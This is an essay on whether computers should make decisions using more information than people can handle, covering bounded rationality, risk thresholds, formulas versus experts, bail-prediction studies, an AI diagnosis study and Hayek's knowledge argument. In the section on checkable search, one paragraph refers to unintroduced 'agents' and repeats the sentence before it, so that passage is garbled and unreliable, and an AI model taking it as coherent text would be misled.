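# Should computers decide with more information than people can handle? Computational reach, foresight and human judgement

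## The question and the two kinds of foresight it involves

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to choose an action or recommend one for a person to approve. Banks use it to stop fraudulent card payments, and American courts consult software that scores defendants by risk. The main argument in its favour is that a computer can read, remember and compare far more than any person. The main doubts concern foresight. Nobody can know the future, however much they have read, and people who hand a decision to a machine may be unable to predict what it will do. How much these doubts matter depends on what goes into a decision, because extra capacity helps with some parts of it and hardly helps with others.

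### The parts of a decision

A US federal judge has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The defendant may skip the hearing or hurt someone if released, but would lose weeks or months of liberty without a conviction if jailed.

The judge starts by gathering information. By statute this covers the charges, the weight of the evidence, the defendant's history and the danger to the community. The law firm Goldstein & Orr explains that the defendant can also have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. The judge then makes a prediction, an estimate of how likely each outcome is. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* cites a ruling that conditions of release need only "reasonably" assure that the defendant appears, so the judge does not have to be certain. The next step is valuation, judging how good or bad each outcome would be. An assault is worse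 than a missed hearing, and the judge has to weigh both against the harm of jailing someone who would have done neither. The judge then orders release, attaches conditions or orders detention, and afterwards has to answer for the result. A detention order needs written findings and reasons, and a higher court can review it. In *Detention Memorandum*, the federal magistrate judge Facciola explains one such order and gives the requirement for written findings and reasons as the reason for writing.

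The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) distinguish prediction from valuation in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and they call working out the payoff of each action in each possible situation "judgment". ("Valuation" is less ambiguous, since people also exercise judgement when they predict.) In their example, a bank approves a card payment if it knows the payment is honest and refuses it if it knows the payment is fraudulent. The bank needs to work out how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer, compared with paying a thief, only when it is unsure. *AI is not magic*, an extract from their book published by the accountancy body ICAEW, adds that the distinction was once academic because people always did both jobs together, but software that only predicts now separates them.

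Their model assumes, but does not show, that only people can do the valuing. Scholars have disputed how much should follow from this assumption. The philosopher Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, would reserve only the choice of basic values for people, while the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wanted computers kept out of judging altogether.

Without this distinction, it is easy to misread a judge's decision. Suppose a judge releases someone whom a statistical model rates as high risk. The judge may have predicted badly, but may also have put a higher value on liberty or seen something in the courtroom that was not in the data. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) faced this problem when it returned to the New York records behind a well-known bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It used a statistical method meant to separate mistaken predictions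 from different preferences and private information.

### Bounded rationality and the argument for reach

People rarely complete all these steps. According to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economic theory of the time required a rational chooser to specify every possible outcome, rank them all consistently and, in the usual version, assign each a definite probability. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. They have limited attention, memory and time to decide.

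On Simon's account, people instead set a level that counts as satisfactory and take the first option that reaches it, which is called "satisficing". Someone selling a house, for example, may decide that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, so the seller cannot compare them all and pick the best, and if none comes near the figure, the seller lowers it. Rules of thumb serve the same purpose. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* gives the example of a household that saves a tenth of its after-tax income every month instead of calculating the ideal sum. The whole idea was named "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper.

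Simon also tried to measure how much work the shortcut saves. In the middle of a chess game, sixteen moves (eight by each player) can unfold in about 10^24 legal ways. When Simon looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible one, he examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

That gap makes machines look attractive. Here, *human capacity* means what a person, or a team of ordinary size, can read, remember and weigh in the time available. *Computational reach* means the amount of information and the number of courses of action that a system can process before the decision is due. *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?* (Bolander, 2019) recounts that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could compute 200 million moves a second. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, had 200 million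 pages of text in memory and could go through most of them in one second. Watson understood the questions less well than its human opponents did, but made up for it with the amount of text it could search.

The argument for reach is that people settle early because their capacity is small, and so miss facts and options that would have led to a better choice. On this argument, a machine with greater reach will choose better because it can settle later, or not at all. Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Imperfect Oracle*, adds that human judgement is biased, meaning that it errs in predictable directions. It is also noisy, meaning that different people judge the same case differently, and so does one person on different days.

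The second step is the weak one. Settling early leads to a worse choice only if further search would have found a better option, and Simon described a case in which it cannot. If outcomes are simply satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the chooser has found an action whose every possible outcome is satisfactory, more information cannot improve the choice. A judge facing a defendant with a trivial charge, a steady job and no record may be close to that position. Machines also stop early. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program, estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. This is still a form of satisficing, though it uses much more computation than a person does.

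The usual reply to the argument for reach is that no amount of processing reveals the future. Sunstein holds that AI will never predict everything accurately. In a talk that Harvard Law School reported in *What AI's good at and what it's not*, he said that one should not ask it to predict revolutions, hit songs or whether two people will fall in love. This is a real limit on machines, and it restricts how much greater reach can improve decisions. But it is an incomplete reason to prefer people, because a judge cannot see the future either. If neither the judge nor the machine can know whether a defendant will flee, the better decider is the one that makes fewer or less harmful mistakes, which could be the machine.

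### Foresight about the world and foresight about the machine

The word "unforeseeable" covers two different problems, and either can occur without the other. *Foresight about the world* is the ability to predict what will happen, or what would happen if somebody took a given action. *Foresight about the machine* is the ability of the people who design it, run it or live with its decisions to predict what it will do.

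An ordinary player who sets a chess engine against another ordinary player can be nearly certain that the engine will win, but cannot say what it will play on move twenty. If the engine's owner could predict each move, the owner would play as well as the engine and would not need it. Access to the code does not remove the difficulty. Bolander counts chess computers of Deep Blue's type among the systems that engineers can inspect and explain, but to find out what such a program will play, they would have to carry out its calculation, and only the program can practically do that in time.

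The reverse is also possible. Suppose a court detained every defendant who had missed two earlier hearings and released everyone else. People could foresee what the court would decide in any case, but not which of the released defendants would come back to court.

The owner of a chess engine has little reason to worry about surprising moves, because the rules confine the engine to the board and define exactly what winning is. Most decisions about people have neither protection. A hospital could be confident that a system would shorten waiting times and still need to know how, because the system might do it by turning away the sickest patients. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might act faster than people could follow and pursue a purpose that people had stated badly. Bolander traces the problem to a trade-off between how flexible and easily trained a system is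 and how much its makers can guarantee about its behaviour.

### Missing knowledge, chance and missing probabilities

Foresight can fail because of missing knowledge or because of chance. Missing knowledge causes *epistemic* uncertainty, which somebody could in principle remove by supplying the knowledge. The judge may not know whether the defendant has a job, for example, but one telephone call would settle it. Chance causes *aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin for dice). On the day of the bail decision, for example, no file can show whether the defendant's bus will break down on the morning of the hearing. More computational reach can reduce epistemic uncertainty if the machine can get at the missing fact, but it doesn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

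The border between the two depends on what anyone could find out before the decision is due. Part of the risk that a bus will break down might be something that somebody could have looked up in the company's maintenance records. Uncertainty about what a computer will do is often entirely epistemic. If a chess program involves no randomness, its code and the position determine its next move, and an owner who doesn't know the move lacks only the result of a calculation.

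Some uncertainty can be expressed in numbers and some may not be. A casino knows the odds of roulette, and a bank can count frauds among millions of past payments, so both face calculable risks. There may be no past cases to count for a war between two states that have never fought, or for the effects of an invention nobody has used. Simon's paper contains a decision rule for each situation. If the probabilities are known, the chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. If the probabilities are unknown, the chooser can look only at the worst outcome of each action and pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This second rule, called max-min, is extremely cautious. A judge who followed it, and who thought a killing worse than a wrongful detention, would detain nearly everyone, because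 almost any release could conceivably end in a killing.

People seem to dislike being forced into either rule. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They kept trying to invent new options that depended less on the uncertain event, which a system that only ranks the options on its list cannot do.

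### When a prediction justifies acting

Where a probability is available, a short formula connects it to action. Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow unless somebody acts. Let C1 be the cost of acting needlessly and C2 the cost of failing to act when action was needed. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C2. Acting is the cheaper course when

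*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Medicine has used thresholds of this kind since at least *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) derives this one for a doctor deciding whether to treat.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate a threshold for surgery on ovarian tumours, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. The harm is 5 for a needless operation, 95 for a missed cancer and 15 for a treated cancer, so failing to treat a cancer adds 80. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, and a patient with a 10% risk of cancer should have the operation. If surgical waiting lists were long, each needless operation would also delay somebody who needs one, and its harm might rise from 5 to 20. The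 threshold would then be 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%, and the same patient should not have the operation, although her tumour and her predicted risk are unchanged. Wynants and colleagues point out that if a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that cancer turns up in 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk, the threshold depends only on the harms. A better model would place some patients well above or below the threshold, but it could not determine what the threshold should be.

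For the judge, C1 and C2 are much more open to dispute. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated a day in jail as bad as a burglary, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. A detained defendant suffers the harm of that month whether or not he would have attacked anyone, and Stevenson and Mayson count it in full, on the ground that the law forbids punishment before trial. C2 is then the harm of the assault minus the harm of the month in jail, which is zero by the median answer. The threshold is therefore C1 / (C1 + 0), or 100%, so only certainty of an aggravated assault would justify a month's detention.

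Real predictions fall far short of that. In a study of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to expect to prevent one such offence. Rearrest misses crimes that the police never solve, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Someone who thought the offence more than forty times as bad as a month in jail would still detain all forty. Stevenson and Mayson concede that there is a strong intuition in favour of giving an accused person's welfare less weight, especially when that person has credibly threatened somebody. A tool that could pick out a group with a 20% risk would cut the number from forty to five, but the judge would still have to decide whether preventing one assault justifies jailing five people for a month.

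## What machines gain by handling more information than people can

To identify a group of defendants with a 20% risk, a court would need much better predictions than COMPAS supplied. A machine can improve on human predictions in three ways. It can always produce the same estimate from the same facts. It can weight a few familiar facts better than people do. And it can use more facts, or search through more courses of action, than a person could. Only the last depends on computational reach, but a computer usually offers all three at once, so a study in which a machine beats people does not by itself show that reach was the reason.

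### Bias, noise and irreducible error

A standard way to score predictions is to square each error and take the average, which makes large errors count for much more than small ones. This average, the mean squared error, has three parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise² + irreducible error

Bias is the average error in judgements of a case. Noise is the standard deviation of those judgements, which measures their spread around their own average. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible method would leave with a given set of inputs.

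Suppose that 10% of defendants with a certain record miss their hearing, and two judges estimate the risk at 13% and 9%. Their average is 11%, so their bias is 1 percentage point. Each judge is 2 points from that average, so their noise is 2 points. Leaving irreducible error aside, their average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. A formula that always gives 12% has a bias of 2 points and no noise, so its average squared error is 2² = 4. The formula has the lower error, although its estimate is further from the truth than the judges' average.

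In practice, irreducible error can be much larger than this difference. Even someone who knew that a defendant's risk was exactly 10% could not tell whether that defendant would appear. This uncertainty adds 10 × 90 = 900 to both scores, which become 905 and 904. Sunstein describes the same pattern in a 2023 lecture, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association). He argues that algorithms do better than people across large populations, but usually not spectacularly better, and that they cannot determine what will happen in an individual case.

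Three of these gains affect different parts of the prediction error. Consistency removes noise. Better weights reduce bias, which may run in opposite directions for different kinds of case. For example, a judge who gives too much weight to the current charge will overestimate the risk of some defendants and underestimate that of others. More facts can lower the irreducible error, because it is irreducible only for the inputs in use. Search is not part of the equation because it improves the list of actions to choose from and does not change the predictions.

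### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing people with formulas long before modern AI. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies in which both worked from the same information about a person. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. Across 136 studies, they found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. Its average lead was modest, at about 10% in accuracy according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, who found formulas substantially ahead in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

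The formulas needed little information. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon whose teachers had rated them after admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the teachers' (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Dawes then put each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college on a common scale and added them up. The total correlated .48 with the teachers' ratings. The committee's figure is shaky, because its rating scale had changed slightly from year to year and Dawes could use only 23 of the students to calculate it. But he and a colleague, Corrigan, had also found in other studies that simple sums predicted better than people did. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome.

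| Prediction | People | Formula imitating those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon teachers' ratings, by the admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

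To build the imitating formula, a statistician works out how much weight a person seems to give each fact, then applies those weights identically to every case. The formula contains no knowledge the person lacked, yet it did better in every row, so most of its advantage must come from consistency. In the formulas with random weights, Dawes and Corrigan fixed only the direction of each fact's effect (better grades always counted in a student's favour, for example). These formulas did about as well as the imitations or better, so the judges' sense of *how much* each fact mattered added very little accuracy.

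Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients. None of the 29 clinical psychologists in that study did better than the fitted formula, and only five did better than equal weights. Dawes estimates that a formula needs fifteen or twenty past cases for each fact before fitting the weights is worthwhile. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and eleven test scores, or about 78 patients per score, while the Illinois grades came from 90 students with ten facts each, or nine students per fact. Collins, in *Model complexity*, relates the success of equal weights to a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, but chance patterns in a small sample cannot distort them. Having many past cases makes it safe to learn the weights instead, so the capacity to process many records becomes useful.

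Even so, people had chosen the facts. Dawes held that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the doctors' recorded features did.

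A university dean was unimpressed by these gains, objecting that the formula's correlation was only about .4 and the committee's about .2, and that "Twice nothing is nothing." Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so the formula accounted for about 16% and the committee about 4%. Dawes asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable at all, given how much chance affects the careers of bright people aged about 20.

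### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison from small studies to whether to release a defendant before trial, a decision that American judges make millions of times a year. Their data covered about 1.46 million cases from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, of which 758,027 required a judge to make this decision. The researchers trained a program on the records of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, using facts that the judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record. They then simulated a policy of jailing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the riskiest.

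In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. The judges did worst with the most dangerous cases. As Sunstein recounts on the Blog of the APA, they released 48.5% of the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and police rearrested 62.7%.

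These estimates are difficult to make because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. Suppose two men have identical records, and the judge jails one because he threatened a witness in the corridor. The program has data only on what happened to the other man, who was safer, so it underestimates the risk of the man in jail. If it then recommends releasing people like him, the simulation will overstate the benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is also common outside criminal justice. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

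Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing judges with each other. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a given court and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and have the program choose which of them to jail as well, until it had jailed as many as the strict judges did. According to Sunstein, the strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. The comparison works because the program only adds to the people lenient judges had jailed. To estimate how many more people a court could safely release, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records.

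Statisticians are still working on what can replace that assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if judges act on information missing from the records, the data in general give only a range for an algorithm's performance. An exact figure requires assuming that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, those the judge releases are as risky as those the judge detains. The "up to" in the bail study's "up to 41.9%" therefore matters, because the evidence for some improvement is much firmer than the evidence for that figure.

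Another objection is that judges may have been pursuing other aims. A judge may jail fewer young defendants than the program would because he or she cares more about the harm jail does to the young. Kleinberg and colleagues replied that their simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities, so missed hearings fell without a rise in assaults. Their reply does not address every aim a judge might have.

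The Crime Lab returned to the same records for a more direct test. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) asked whether any set of aims, combined with any private information, could reconcile a judge's decisions with accurate predictions. For at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges, no such combination could. These judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. In simulations, replacing them with a statistical rule did at least as well as leaving them in place, over a range of views about how to weigh jail against missed hearings.

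The test has to limit the aims a judge might have, because a researcher who could invent any aim could justify any decision. Rambachan and Ludwig allowed the judges' aims to depend on a few recorded facts, such as race, age and whether the charge was a felony. If a judge was reluctant to jail married people, and married people were also more or less likely to appear in court, the test could mistake that preference for an error. The test also cannot show that the remaining judges made no mistakes, because some may be too small or irregular to detect. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the same proportion may not hold today.

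In the bail study, the judge had at least as much information about each defendant as the program did, and also saw the defendant, although the study is often cited as a case of a machine using more information. Sunstein cites work by Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan in which defendants' mugshots predicted judges' decisions even after allowing for race, skin colour and demographics. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed or had wider faces. They also gave the current charge too much weight, treating high-risk people as safe if it was minor and low-risk people as dangerous if it was serious. The remedy for these errors is to weigh the existing facts better and ignore some of them.

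The program's reach came from the number of past cases it could use. In the sample that Rambachan and Ludwig used, the 25 busiest judges each heard about 9,700 cases in five years. But even if every recorded characteristic had only two possible values, the 569,265 cases in the whole sample would fall into 134,062 different combinations, with an average of about four cases in each. A judge who tried to recall defendants exactly like the present one would hardly ever find any. A statistical model can use hundreds of thousands of partly similar cases to estimate how much each fact matters. Judges also know things that the records omit, and whether they use that knowledge well when they override such a model is a separate question. In a study by Crystal Yang, mentioned in Harvard Law School's report of Sunstein's talk, only 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm.

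### Whether more facts help

Using more facts does not always make predictions much more accurate. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear formula using two facts predicted reoffending nearly as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 137. The two facts were the defendant's age and total number of previous convictions (Chicago Policy Review, *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*). Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online, most with little or no experience of criminal justice. Each person judged 50 defendants. They were right 62% of the time about who would reoffend within two years, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

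The experiment made the task unusually easy for people, so it does not show that the other 135 facts were useless. Each description contained only five facts, all relevant to risk, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A judge has to pick the relevant facts out of a mass of reports and statements, and may never learn how a case turned out.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) changed these conditions. When the researchers repeated the original set-up, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, close to the original result. They then used cases in which only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%. Those without feedback did worst because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers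 repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was. COMPAS's 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that no defendant would be rearrested would have scored the same.

To test whether more facts helped, Lin and colleagues used records from a different risk tool, the LSI-R, which included ten further facts about things such as work, education and drinking. Adding these to the original five hardly changed the percentage of correct answers, for people or for statistical models. But that percentage is too coarse a measure here. If almost every defendant has a risk below 50%, the best yes-or-no answer is "no" nearly every time, whatever the extra facts are.

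The extra facts did help the models rank defendants by risk. In one set of cases, the half of the defendants whom people rated as riskiest contained 58% of those who went on to reoffend, barely more than the 50% expected in a random half. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own model. In the other set, the figures were 57%, 62% and 66%. With only the original five facts, people had generally done about as well as the models.

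This shows a gain from more information, which would be valuable to an authority that can supervise only half of its released prisoners. But people struggled with weighing the fifteen facts against each other rather than with reading them, which anybody can do in a minute. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment cannot show how far a judge or probation officer would have fallen behind. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results, and that all sides agreed that neither people nor algorithms came close to predicting perfectly.

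### AI and physicians

Medicine gives a better idea of what large language models can do with a long, untidy record. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024, extended in 2025), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of fewer than eighty emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced physicians each proposed diagnoses from the text of the record at three points: on arrival, after a doctor's first examination, and on admission to a ward. On arrival, the model's diagnoses were right or very close in about two thirds of cases, compared with about half for the physicians. By admission, both the model and the physicians were more accurate, and the gap had narrowed.

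The machine's advantage was largest when the patient's record contained the least information, which suggests that it didn't come from reading more about the patient. The model had probably learned more medicine than any one doctor remembers, so a few lines about a patient were enough to suggest an uncommon disease. This is also a form of reach, because it depends on how much text the system was trained on long before the patient arrived.

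The comparison covers only part of a doctor's work. Nurses and doctors had seen the patients and written the notes, so people were still selecting and recording the facts, as in Einhorn's biopsy study. The physicians in the comparison also worked from the notes, without examining anyone. Sunstein told his Harvard audience that relying on algorithms instead of doctors could save a lot of money with the same results, but the study cannot establish this because it tested diagnosis, not what happened to patients under treatment. The model is also old, so the study is a poor guide to the size of today's gap.

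### Search when the answer can be checked

Handling more information helps most in problems with fixed rules and answers that a computer can check. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can reject a faulty argument using little computing time, and only one argument has to pass.

The agents could fail on almost every attempt because they needed only one argument that passed a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step. Rejecting a faulty argument takes little computing time, so more attempts improve the chance of success, and nobody has to rely on the agents' own assessment of their work. Bail decisions have no comparable check. A court learns whether a release was a mistake only months later, after the defendant or a victim has been harmed, and it never learns whether a detention was a mistake. If ten thousand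 agents each proposed a way to handle a defendant, the judge would have no checker to identify the best one.

People can search much less than computers do because they know where to look. Dawes notes that a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than an expert player but is better at seeing which ones deserve attention. Deep Blue made up for weaker selection by examining far more positions than any person could. It could do this because the rules of chess let it work out the consequences of every move.

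## Information that never reaches the machine

A chess program has complete information about the board, but a program that makes decisions about people has only a file, and the fact that matters may not be in it. Perhaps nobody recorded it, or only someone directly involved knows it, such as a defendant's sister who plans to drive him to court. It may also be tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say what she noticed. In each case the uncertainty is epistemic, because somebody has the missing knowledge, but a machine can't get that knowledge by processing the same file more thoroughly.

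### Hayek, Lange and the planned economy

The classic argument about such knowledge comes from a dispute over whether a government could run an economy from the centre. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is idle, a warehouse has surplus stock or a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics lose much of this knowledge because their compilers must combine things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

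That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices supplied most of this information. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Manufacturers then use less of it without needing to know which happened.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations behind those prices in less than a second, and called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". Markets adjust slowly and can overshoot, and each price change makes some people richer and others poorer. A computer could make the adjustments in its calculations before they affected anyone.

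This answers an objection that Lange attributed to Hayek and Lionel Robbins, that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once, but not Hayek's 1945 argument about where the numbers in the equations come from. To write the equation for tin, a planner must know how much tin every factory would buy at every price. The manager of a cannery may not know how much tin the factory could save until the price doubles and the manager has to look for a substitute. Trial and error produces the answer because real managers respond to each new price, whereas a computer that replaces trial and error would have to be given the answer beforehand.

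Lange's proposal therefore assumes that the data exist before people act and that a planner can collect them. Hayek assumed that they exist only in scattered pieces and go out of date quickly. Most of his own examples, such as the half-empty ship, are facts that exist whether or not anyone reports them. Better communications weaken that part of the argument, but they don't help with the cannery, where there is nothing to report yet. Lange conceded something similar about long-term investment, which changes the data on which a plan rests. For example, people did not want television sets until there was a television industry.

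### Whether AI makes central control work

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning more local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send, and by letting a headquarters process more of that data. In their model, a headquarters and its local managers, such as those of a café chain, can divide ownership of the premises and equipment in different ways.

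If a manager's knowledge cannot leave her head, the model favours letting her own the café, however much information headquarters can process. Ownership gives her a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If the knowledge can travel, and the cafés are alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number that headquarters can process. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with others, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, central ownership is sure to be better if λ is above about 4.8 when headquarters can process 25 cafés, or above about 1.2 when it can process all 100. Central ownership can still be better below these figures, but the formula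 doesn't guarantee it. Reach makes a large difference in this model, but only after the knowledge has become transferable.

Some companies centralised such decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer traffic. Walmart's central managers chose what each store would stock, using sales data that the stores sent by satellite. Both companies could do this because their tills recorded much of what they needed to know. But tills don't record what customers would have bought if the shop had stocked it.

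In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb, who helped to distinguish prediction from valuation, replies that knowledge could also move from headquarters to local owners. He points out that a franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge of its own, about marketing and supply chains for example, while many of a local café's routines are already in the franchise manual. With AI, an independent owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does, and might not need a franchise.

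Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the gains from coordination to favour central decision-making. They point to the four largest American retailers, whose market share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This evidence is indirect, because a large company can still let its local managers make decisions. They also list knowledge that machines may continue to lack, such as what to do in rare situations, how to read a face, and what people with unusual tastes want, though they expect this list to shrink.

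### The broken leg

The usual argument for letting people overrule a formula is that formulas miss rare situations. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared formulas with clinicians, gave an example that psychologists still use. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare in the past data for anyone to estimate their effect. A person can tell without such data that the man is now unlikely to go, and should change the prediction at once.

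The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to confirm and its effect is obvious. Most of the facts that tempt people to overrule a formula are less clear, such as a defendant's apparent remorse or an applicant's good interview. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, research shows that clinicians who are free to overrule the formula perform worse.

This can happen even to a reviewer who spots every real broken leg. Suppose a formula that gives yes-or-no answers is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Ten of the cases it gets wrong involve a real broken leg, and the reviewer corrects all ten. The reviewer also mistakenly sees a broken leg in 100 other cases. The formula is right in 80 of those, so reversing its answers makes 80 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Overall, the number of right answers falls from 800 to 750.

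If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override helps only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Without the new fact, this formula is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the fact must be more than four times as common among the cases the formula gets wrong as among those it gets right. A broken leg easily passes that test, but a good interview probably doesn't.

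People rarely do this calculation and tend to trust their impressions too much. Ruscio (2000) reports that human judges are usually more confident than their accuracy justifies, and that they and others mistake this confidence for a sign of accuracy. The most confident judges are also the least likely to use a formula.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides of this kind in 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool gave each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 by adding up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it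 recommended detaining.

A judge might override the tool because they predict a different outcome or because they want to release more people. To isolate the predictions, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. The judge had predicted better than the tool if a smaller proportion of the judge's group missed court or was arrested again.

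Some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, so the problem of selective labels arose again. As in the New York study, the researchers got round it by comparing judges who had received similar cases. They took all defendants with scores below some cut-off. For each judge, they plotted the share of these defendants released against the share of those released who later missed court or were arrested. They then extended the line through these points to where a judge would have released everyone below the cut-off, to estimate how the whole group would have behaved.

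By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking the same number of people at random, though that estimate is imprecise (a standard error of 14 percentage points). The researchers also weighted each offence by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others, and 91% still did worse than the tool.

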